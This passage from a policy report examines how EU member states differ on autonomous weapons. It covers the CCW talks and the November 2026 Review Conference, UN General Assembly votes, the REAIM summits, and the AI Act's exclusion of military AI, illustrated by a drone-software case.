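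Nine of the ten governments that signed the August paper also signed the September statement. The Netherlands did not, probably because a Dutch ambassador was chairing the talks and had to appear impartial, although this had not stopped it from signing the August paper. In total, 16 member states signed at least one of the two texts. The 11 that signed neither were Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

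A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, because a small foreign ministry may not have had anyone to read the draft in time, and some governments dislike joint statements on principle. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also reports that support has since grown, with 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations by September 2026, up from 46 the previous November.

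A recorded vote can reveal differences between member states that share an EU position. Poland abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/57 of 1 December 2025 on autonomous weapons, which Austria had sponsored with a diverse group of states. An EU paper dated only a week earlier had recalled the EU's support for the two-tier approach. Poland broke no promise by abstaining, since the paper did not specify how members should vote.

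The UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly has 193 members, so that total alone does not show that all 27 EU governments voted in favour.

### Why the members disagree

Austria has the most settled view. It sponsored all three Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025, and its reply to the UN supported a legally binding instrument. At the September 2026 meeting, its delegate said that drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons was "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative".

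Ireland told the same meeting that negotiations were overdue after more than ten years of talks. It conceded that the elements were less ambitious than it had wanted, but argued that states could settle the open questions while negotiating. The week before, Ireland, Brazil and Norway had coordinated a statement by 47 states that made the same case.

Belgium has worked with both the more cautious and the more ambitious governments. In September it presented a paper with France, Germany and Singapore that set out possible mandates and types of instrument without recommending any. In November it was one of the seven states leading the push for a treaty within a year.

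France and Germany have been more careful about wording. In September, France said it hoped the Review Conference would adopt a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", in the English interpretation of its speech. This is weaker than the readiness to negotiate that it had endorsed a year earlier. Germany praised the experts' consensus and looked forward to more of it, but did not mention negotiations. Both countries may have been cautious because they wanted to keep the major military powers in the talks.

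By October they had changed their position. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), again based on the Guardian, lists France, Germany, Ireland and Italy among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. After that, France and Germany differed from Austria mainly over how hard to press for a deadline.

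The Netherlands put more stress on military needs. In its 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, *UNGA 1C80*, the government recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and insisted that their use comply with humanitarian law. Where current law falls short, it wanted clear measures that do not depend on a particular technology, partly so that companies would know which rules to design for.

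The states nearest to Russia have the most obvious reason for reluctance. Poland, the three Baltic states, Romania and Slovakia signed neither of the 2025 texts. They may fear that Russia would ignore a new restriction that the EU observed. The EU Military Committee's warning against an early ban rests on a similar worry. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

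Distance from Russia explains only part of the pattern. Finland, which has the longest Russian border of any EU member, signed both texts, while Croatia, Greece and Malta are far from the front and signed neither. NATO membership explains even less. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, lists France, Germany and 12 other NATO states among the supporters of the September statement. Cyprus and Malta, which are outside NATO, did not support it. Habit and the size of a country's foreign ministry probably explain some of the missing signatures.

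### Does unanimity weaken the position?

Critics of unanimity argue that it lets the most reluctant government control the text, so the EU asks only for what every member already accepts. The September 2026 statement fits this description. Fifteen of the 27 members had signed a text in favour of moving to negotiations, and Austria and Ireland called for them that same morning. The EU's representative spoke only of building on a "positive outcome" and gave no indication that most members wanted to negotiate.

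However, the common position commits governments that have signed little else. The 11 members absent from both 2025 texts have endorsed human control and the two-tier approach through the EU. Ukraine also endorsed them by signing the November 2025 paper, even though it was at war. Some of these governments might have rejected a stronger text that called for a treaty, and under the unanimity rule the EU would then have had no common text.

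There is much less evidence that the shared line has changed any government's vote or national position. The closest case is Hungary, which joined the call for negotiations in November 2025. But it did so through a statement led by Brazil, and nothing public connects the decision with EU coordination. France, Germany and Italy also acted outside the EU's own procedure when they called for a mandate in October 2026, as part of a group of states that Ireland had assembled. Poland's abstention is evidence against the shared line having changed votes.

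A bolder EU text would probably have made little difference in Geneva, because the CCW needs the consent of all its parties. In November 2026 Russia refused to let the Review Conference use even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states settled for more talks with no firm commitment to rules. Løvold, who works for an organisation that promotes such rules, blames the consensus principle for a "lowest-common-denominator outcome". EU governments had already gone through a similar process to agree their own position before they arrived.

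The need for unanimity could disadvantage the EU more in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. With the nine partners that aligned with it in May 2025, the EU speaks for 36 states, almost a fifth of the membership. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW from now on. The EU has no agreed position if they do. Its November 2025 paper named the CCW as "the relevant international forum" for autonomous weapons, and all 27 governments would have to agree before EU diplomats could argue for another.

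## Arguing the EU position in the United Nations and other global talks

In global forums on military AI, EU diplomats can speak, circulate papers and lobby other delegations, but only states can vote, block a decision or ratify a treaty. Any further rights the EU has depend on each forum's rules.

### The EU's status in each forum

The EU has more rights in the UN General Assembly than most observers. Under a resolution that the Assembly adopted in 2011, EU representatives may speak early in debates alongside those of other major groups, circulate documents in the EU's own name, and present proposals and amendments agreed by its member states. The Assembly votes on an EU proposal only if a state asks it to. The EU may not co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates. In its first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to invite the views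 of regional organisations as well as states, and the EU replied in 2025.

The EU's position in the CCW is weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that the EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995 and that all 27 member states are parties. But observers speak by long-standing practice, and the parties must adopt each meeting's agenda by consensus. A single party can therefore reopen the question of whether observers may speak by withholding its consent.

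In recent years the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine, and in November 2026 a Russian representative accused it of abusing its observer status. At two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, about mines and explosive remnants of war, Russia set conditions for going ahead. Observers would have to speak in a single block at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole block would stop if any state party alleged a breach. Ireland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, said this amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that it would undermine the powers of the conference president. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected, and both meetings ended without an agenda.

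The following Monday, Russia blocked the agenda of the Seventh Review Conference itself (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates got around the veto by meeting informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that Russia kept out observers, including the EU. The EU therefore had to rely on its member governments to argue its position in the most important week of the talks.

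The EU's criticism of Russia gave Moscow a pretext for delay, and the dispute took up time in a conference of only five days. The dispute probably did not change the result, because Russia opposed the proposed mandate until the last night and could have found another procedural objection if the EU had never mentioned Ukraine.

The REAIM summits have no treaty, membership or voting. Governments choose whether to endorse the final text, so legal status matters less there than hosting the summit and drafting the text.

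### The expert talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave their expert group from 2024 to 2026 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he updated as talks continued. Bruun and colleagues describe its five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. In 2025 the group met for ten days and went through the text several times.

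This method narrowed some disputes. In the dispute over whether to keep the word "lethal", the ICRC suggested adding a sentence clarifying that a weapon is not excluded merely because it does not kill. The idea received wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States, which had insisted on keeping the word.

The chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" was a compromise over a more basic disagreement. As Bruun and colleagues explain, "meaningful human control" implies that a person must keep making analytical decisions while the weapon is in use. Under a standard that depends on context, a ship's missile defence system on the open sea might need less human involvement than a drone searching for vehicles in a town. The group had already recognised the importance of context in its 2019 guiding principles.

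The phrase did not settle whether the law already requires such control, a question on which Pakistan and the ICRC sided with Austria against the United States. India and Israel were concerned instead with whether people would have to exercise control and judgement at every stage, from design to deployment and use. A commander may be able to meet a requirement for control before launch by limiting the area and duration of an attack, but control during use may require a working radio link to the weapon, which an enemy can jam.

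The group held its last session under the mandate in September 2026. On the final day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. The group did adopt a set of elements, but Løvold says the United States and Russia heavily watered down its report, and compares this to "death by a thousand paper cuts".

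EU members' influence on the draft is fairly easy to see, and it did not require a common EU position. The chair, a Dutch diplomat, wrote the compromise phrase. Bruun and colleagues cite the August 2025 paper by ten EU members and Norway for the argument that the text needs both "control" and "judgement" because they serve different purposes. But the mandate required any chair to produce a draft, and the idea that control depends on context was several years old, so the Dutch chair probably contributed the wording more than the idea.

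### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the Geneva talks, supporters of a treaty proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Reuters put the number at around 100. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up more than three quarters of its 128 members. However, fewer than 98 would probably ratify a treaty, because a government risks little by declaring itself open to negotiations that others are certain to block.

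Løvold, a critic of the consensus rule, gives the most detailed account of how the proposal shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, the sign for text that is not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
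- That night, the treaty's supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". They then gave up the presumption.
- At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified that the instrument would be binding.
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

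The conference adopted this last version on 21 November. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. Both the group and the parties that consider its report must work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop a protocol at either stage.

Russia obstructed the mandate most openly. Its delegation argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the delegation's head reportedly told others that he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans wanted a text everyone could accept. Still, the American opening offer was five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines,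 well short of a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom also resisted binding rules.

Reports differ on what France and Germany wanted. The Guardian reported that both resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Politico, as summarised by Stanciuc, reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Politico's account is more specific and fits better with the two countries' support for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier. Either way, they disagreed with Austria about the legal force of the result as well as the deadline. The late-night drafts also combined binding and non-binding provisions, so they may have come from the French idea.

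Austria, Belgium and Ireland softened their position in the final hours, as did Brazil. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, had warned on Friday that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). These governments could also have vetoed the weak text under the consensus rule, but they judged that two more years of talks were better than no mandate. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse" in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

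EU members supplied much of the pressure for a treaty. Ireland led the October call for a mandate, and three of the seven leading states in November were EU members. Without them, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand would probably have made the same case with fewer allies, and Russia would still have refused. The EU as an institution had little chance to affect the wording once the talks became informal.

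### Military AI in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly first considered military AI as a subject of its own in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. That year, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on it.

In that resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, from before its design to its decommissioning. It also recognised the need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force, and commissioned the Secretary-General's 2025 report. The resolution excluded civilian AI and largely excluded autonomous weapons, which kept the new process from competing with the one in Geneva. Only 31 states replied to the Secretary-General, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous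 weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less capacity to deal with military AI in general, or less developed positions on it.

A second Dutch and South Korean resolution followed on 1 December 2025, when the Assembly also adopted Austria's third resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues list the votes and the main sponsors of both:

| Resolution of December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining | EU members among the main sponsors |
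|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | 26 |

The last column shows how differently EU governments treated the two subjects. All except Hungary sponsored the military AI text, in which the Assembly decided only to hold more discussions. Only Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta sponsored the other text, which called on the CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". Many more EU members voted for that text than sponsored it, but sponsoring takes more commitment because a government has to put its name to the text in advance.

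The United States voted against both resolutions in 2025, although it had supported the one on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration. US opposition would have blocked a decision in the CCW, but it did not stop the Assembly from adopting the resolutions. The autonomous weapons resolution of autumn 2026 passed with almost the same support as the 2025 one.

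The military AI resolution led to the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Regional organisations could attend, so the EU could take part in its own right. The Assembly asked participants to share their views on the Secretary-General's report but gave them no power to adopt rules. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva over New York because diplomats in Geneva had gained relevant expertise during a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. The Assembly would need to take a further decision to establish the dedicated process on military AI that Guterres had recommended.

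The Netherlands is the clearest case of an EU member influencing global talks on military AI, because the report and the exchanges both followed directly from resolutions it co-sponsored. The EU's votes were not needed, since the 2025 resolution would still have passed by at least 140 votes to 5 if all 27 members had abstained. South Korea could perhaps have found another partner, but the Netherlands had already spent years building support through REAIM.

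Austria also used the Assembly to broaden the debate on autonomous weapons. Its 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, the first meeting on these weapons that the Assembly had mandated at UN headquarters. Ninety-six states took part. They discussed issues that the CCW talks in Geneva largely leave aside because they focus on the law of armed conflict, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups will obtain them. Most states still wanted the New York meetings to complement the Geneva talks rather than replace them.

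### The REAIM summits

EU members have hosted two of the three REAIM summits. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action on the responsible military use of AI. A similar number endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

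These totals do not show whether every EU member endorsed each text. Either answer is awkward for the EU in the case of A Coruña, where the 35 endorsing governments included Britain, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. If all 27 EU members also endorsed the text, only four governments besides these did so. If some EU members did not, the EU failed to unite behind a voluntary text at a summit held in a member state. Some governments may have endorsed it after the summit, as can happen with voluntary declarations.

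Governments may still have been interested in the subject despite the drop from about 60 to 35, since 167 states had voted for the military AI resolution only two months earlier. A government may find it easier to vote for talks at the UN than to endorse principles for its own forces, and the American withdrawal probably made some allies more cautious.

The Netherlands and South Korea deserve credit for starting REAIM when no UN body was discussing military AI in general. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent expert body set up after the Hague summit, published its recommendations in September 2025. South Korea launched them at a UN Security Council debate it had convened, which gave REAIM some visibility while the third summit was delayed. Spain kept the series going by hosting that summit in 2026, but as host it could not make governments sign.

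### Whether to leave the consensus forum

Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons now have three options: stay in the CCW until at least 2028, take negotiations to the General Assembly, or draft a treaty outside the UN.

The main argument for the CCW is its membership. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties, so rules adopted there would have the consent of states with some of the most advanced weapons. The experts also have a draft to work from. The main argument against it is the consensus rule. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement. This gives disproportionate power to any state willing to withhold its agreement. According to the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt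 a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing explosives left after a war.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Its resolutions are not binding, but it can convene treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty and open it for signature. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power that does not support a text at first may still accept it later. The 98 states counted in November 2026 are just over half of the Assembly's 193 members, although a treaty would also need governments to ratify it.

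The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are the precedents for negotiating entirely outside the UN. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their restrictions on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in December 1997. Ten years later, after a CCW review conference had failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, Norway started a similar process. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008, about 15 months after the first meeting. EU members were prominent in both efforts. Austria wrote the first draft of the mine treaty, and Ireland hosted the final negotiations on cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states could also negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months.

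The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions, and opponents of a separate process expect them to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. Supporters reply that a treaty can affect states outside it by making a weapon disreputable. There is some evidence for this. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and restricted their use for years. But the effect weakened in wartime, when the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

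Autonomous weapons may also be harder to restrict by treaty than mines. Major armies could give up mines without losing much strength, but many now regard autonomy as central to future warfare. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, whereas a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A treaty without the leading military powers would still bind the armies and companies of the states that joined, but it would only indirectly restrain those most likely to use the most advanced systems.

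A separate treaty would probably also divide the EU. Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Poland and Romania never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025. Several of these governments have since decided to leave the mine treaty. France and Germany would have to choose between Austria's campaign and the major powers they wanted to keep in the talks. The EU itself could not become a party if the new treaty, like the earlier two, were open only to states.

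Pressure to negotiate outside the CCW has grown since the Geneva conference. Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a new process. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries before the conference to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munitions treaties. Most governments have so far preferred the CCW. Bruun and colleagues observed that its 2024–26 mandate made states cautious in other forums because they did not want to pre-empt the result, and the 2027–28 mandate could easily have the same effect.

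States can prepare an alternative without leaving the CCW. They could draft a treaty through meetings in New York while the expert group continues in Geneva, and take it to a vote if the group has produced nothing binding by the end of 2028. A credible alternative might make the United States more willing to compromise, since it would have less influence over a treaty written without it. The alternative would probably have less effect on Russia, which may be content to stay outside. Individual EU members could begin this work now, without waiting for the EU's common position to change.

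## Regulating AI at home while leaving military systems out

The EU can regulate AI sold in its own market without consent from Russia or the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies to foreign companies that sell there, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### How the AI Act grades duties by risk

Under the AI Act, duties depend on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. The relevant use is the system's intended purpose, as specified by its maker in the instructions and advertising. The same image-recognition program can therefore be subject to heavy duties at a border post and almost none in a museum.

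| Level of risk | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; mass scraping of photos to build face-recognition databases | Ban | 2 February 2025 for the original bans |
| High, in listed areas | Recruitment, policing, border control | Full set of duties before and after sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High, in regulated products | AI safety components in medical devices | Similar duties, combined with product law | 2 August 2028 |
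| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, with extra time for marking some content |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties | |

A 2026 amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

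Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems and fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and representative data, and document how it works. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and check that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

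A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities, so a police force may face a smaller penalty than its supplier.

The Act names eight sensitive areas, including law enforcement, critical infrastructure, and migration and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can be high-risk under the guidelines even if a person is involved in the decision. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so providing it does not exempt a company from the others.

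### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. An American firm could therefore use AI to analyse satellite images in Virginia and send the results to a European army without coming under the Act.

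Both exclusions apply "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so they depend on the purpose rather than the organisation. A private contractor that analyses reconnaissance footage for an army is outside the Act. France's gendarmerie has military status, but it comes under the Act when it does ordinary police work.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A company that markets one product to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act for that product. The Act still doesn't restrict the army's use of it, because the words "in so far" allow the Act to cover one use of a system and not another.

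A military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. Kulueva, in a policy brief for the European Student Think Tank, quotes the passage of Recital 24 that lists civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes as examples. Under the recital, whoever uses the system for the new purpose should make sure that it complies with the Act. Recitals explain a law's articles and help courts interpret them, but they do not create duties by themselves.

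An army may use a civilian AI system "with or without modification", and Recital 24 of the AI Act confirms that this use is outside the Act. The company must still meet its duties for the civilian version. But the Act does not require anyone to test the system again for its military use, even if that use is far more dangerous than the one its developers intended.

Recital 24 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two legal reasons for excluding military uses. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states. National and common defence policies are also subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. For national security, they also cited the operational needs of the services concerned and the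 national rules that already govern them.

Governments also had commercial reasons. *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War* (Torregrosa Basco, 2026), a paper for an organisation of European army commanders, reports that some member states objected late in the negotiations that the rules would make European companies less competitive. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had already excluded exclusively military systems, so the late dispute was mostly about how much further the exclusion should go. The final text added national security and made clear that the exclusion applied no matter who carried out the activity.

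Adding national security to the exclusions created the hardest boundary to draw, because the Act covers public security, which includes most police work. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission says that the exclusions should be read narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines also place the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, within the Act, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes.

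The exclusion may also conflict with earlier judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU rules still apply when a government pursues national security by imposing obligations on private firms in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act, however, exempts private firms working on national security as well as the state. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion, though this would probably affect intelligence and surveillance more than weapons.

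### One drone program, three buyers

If a European company develops software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage and sells it to an army for reconnaissance, the AI Act places no duties on either the company or the army. The army must still obey humanitarian law, and the contract may require accuracy tests, but the company does not have to produce the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems.

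The company then offers the same software to a border police force, which is a law enforcement purpose, so the Act applies. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks on travel documents. A version that detected only vehicles would probably not be on the list.

As the provider, the company must now show what data it trained the software on and whether the data suit the new task. Software trained on footage of soldiers in open country may perform poorly when families cross a forest at night. The company must also measure accuracy, write instructions and register the system in a restricted part of an EU database. For border systems like this one, the company carries out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector. The border police, as deployer, must assess the effect on fundamental rights, train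 the officers who oversee the system and keep its logs.

If the army handed over its drones, the border police would have to make sure that the software complied. Article 25 of the Act also gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A police force would struggle to meet those duties without the company's training records, which the army might have classified.

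The border police could buy the software now, in December 2026, but these duties for high-risk systems would apply only from 2 December 2027. A system already in service could have until 2 August 2030, the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The bans already apply, as the German regulator confirms in *Prohibited practices*, but they do not cover ordinary detection of people from the air.

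A government might also argue that the drones serve national security. Poland has stationed soldiers on its border with Belarus since 2021, and a single drone flight there could serve border control by helping officers find migrants and defence by detecting Belarusian or Russian forces. Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military and security purposes, the better reading is that the Act applies to the border-control use even if soldiers fly the drone. A ministry that wanted to keep the system secret could still claim that the exclusion applies, and a court ruling could take years.

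Finally, the company sells the software to a civilian mountain rescue service. The Act applies, but finding a missing hiker is not on the list of high-risk uses. The company and the rescue service must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and data protection law covers the footage. The Act does not oblige the company to show the rescuers how often the software overlooks a person lying in snow.

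If the rescue service used the software to decide which emergency teams to send first, the software would probably be high-risk and the service would have more duties. If the software also steered the drone away from power lines, it could count as a safety component of the drone, and the Act mostly leaves those to EU aviation law.

The strictest rules therefore apply to the second buyer. The rescue service has little protection because the Act treats its use as low-risk, and would do so even if the company had never sold the software to an army.

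### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Critics say that the exclusion lets military systems be developed without civilian safeguards and then enter civilian life. The journalist Besliu (2026) collects their arguments in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, warns that the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred, while military development remains largely unregulated. Some European companies sell AI to both armies and police forces, and the Act also gives the police exemptions.

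Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, thinks that checking military AI only when it is sold for civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. The data may be classified, include people who never consented, or reflect the biases of a particular operation. Ajanovic adds that developers design military systems to treat people as potential threats, and that this way of thinking carries over into civilian use.

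This objection is partly right. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document its training data, so a company that cannot disclose the data should not be able to complete a lawful assessment. But the company usually makes that assessment itself, and regulators may look at it only after a complaint or an accident. They also cannot repeat decisions that developers took years earlier. A company does not have to make this assessment for a civilian use outside the high-risk list.

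There is less evidence that untested military tools have already caused harm in this way. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, points to the face-recognition companies Clearview AI and Corsight. Clearview AI reportedly works closely with the US immigration agency ICE, and Corsight with the Israeli military. Corsight claims to recognise people from less than half of a face. These cases show that the same technology serves security forces and other customers, but neither shows an army's software entering European civilian life without proper tests. HENSOLDT, a German defence company whose mission computers can link military sensors to civilian aircraft electronics, told Besliu that it had not supplied these computers or sensors for civilian purposes.

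Defenders of the exclusion reply that defence is a national power. This explains why the EU cannot tell an army how to use AI, but not fully why it could not regulate what companies sell to armies. The EU already has directives on defence procurement and on transfers of defence products between member states. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows governments to depart from market rules to protect essential security interests. According to the European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a plan to reduce regulation of the defence industry, the necessity and proportionality of such measures have to be examined case by case. The treaties therefore allow some rules on military products, although a government with a good security reason could depart from them.

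A second reply is that military AI is still subject to law. Humanitarian law applies whenever an army uses AI in an armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which all EU members have joined, also requires each state to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, adds that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory".

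These rules limit what an army may lawfully do with the drone software, but they do less to address the critics' main concern, which is later civilian use. A weapons review is a check on whether an army could use a weapon lawfully in war, and it provides little evidence about whether the software works equally well on all travellers at a border. Governments carry out the reviews themselves and seldom publish them. Software that only collects information may go unreviewed if the ministry does not regard it as a means of warfare.

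The most practical argument for the exclusion is that armed forces must be able to adapt quickly. Drone units in Ukraine have changed their software within weeks to get around Russian jamming, and a new conformity assessment after each major change would slow them down. The exclusion protects this freedom well, since an army may modify even a civilian product. But the argument does not justify lighter checks once the software leaves the army, and here the Act's text is in line with the critics' view. The weaknesses at that stage are that the company assesses its own compliance, the deadlines are late, and the Act does not treat many civilian uses as high-risk.

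### Ways to fill the gap

Torregrosa Basco proposes a separate EU framework for military and dual-use AI. It would copy the AI Act's risk levels, cover systems from research to use, and allow a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Companies would follow the same rules in all 27 member states, and regulators could enforce them. But rules on how armies use AI would probably require a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify. Member states cannot agree to ask for a global treaty on autonomous weapons, so they are unlikely to give the EU power over their own autonomous weapons.

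A narrower law might avoid that problem. Torregrosa Basco argues that the EU's existing powers over research, technology and the internal market could cover the development and sale of military AI. The Council normally passes internal market laws by qualified majority, so a single government could not block one. But the states that pressed for the exclusion would resist, and some would challenge the law in court. The law would also not control how an army uses a product after buying it.

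Kulueva would rather revise the AI Act to include military AI, partly because governments that rely on AI trained on different data might interpret the same cyberattack differently. Common standards could reduce that danger, but adding them to the AI Act would face the same treaty obstacle as a separate law. They would also fit poorly in a law meant mainly for companies and public services.

A shared code of conduct would be much easier to adopt. The member states could commit to testing, record-keeping and human control without giving up any power, and they could start from the European Defence Agency's definitions. Nobody could enforce the code, and a government under military pressure might ignore it. But a voluntary code can later become binding. In 1998 the member states adopted a non-binding code on arms exports, and ten years later they turned it into a legally binding common position.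 National authorities still decide on each export licence, and they interpret the criteria differently.

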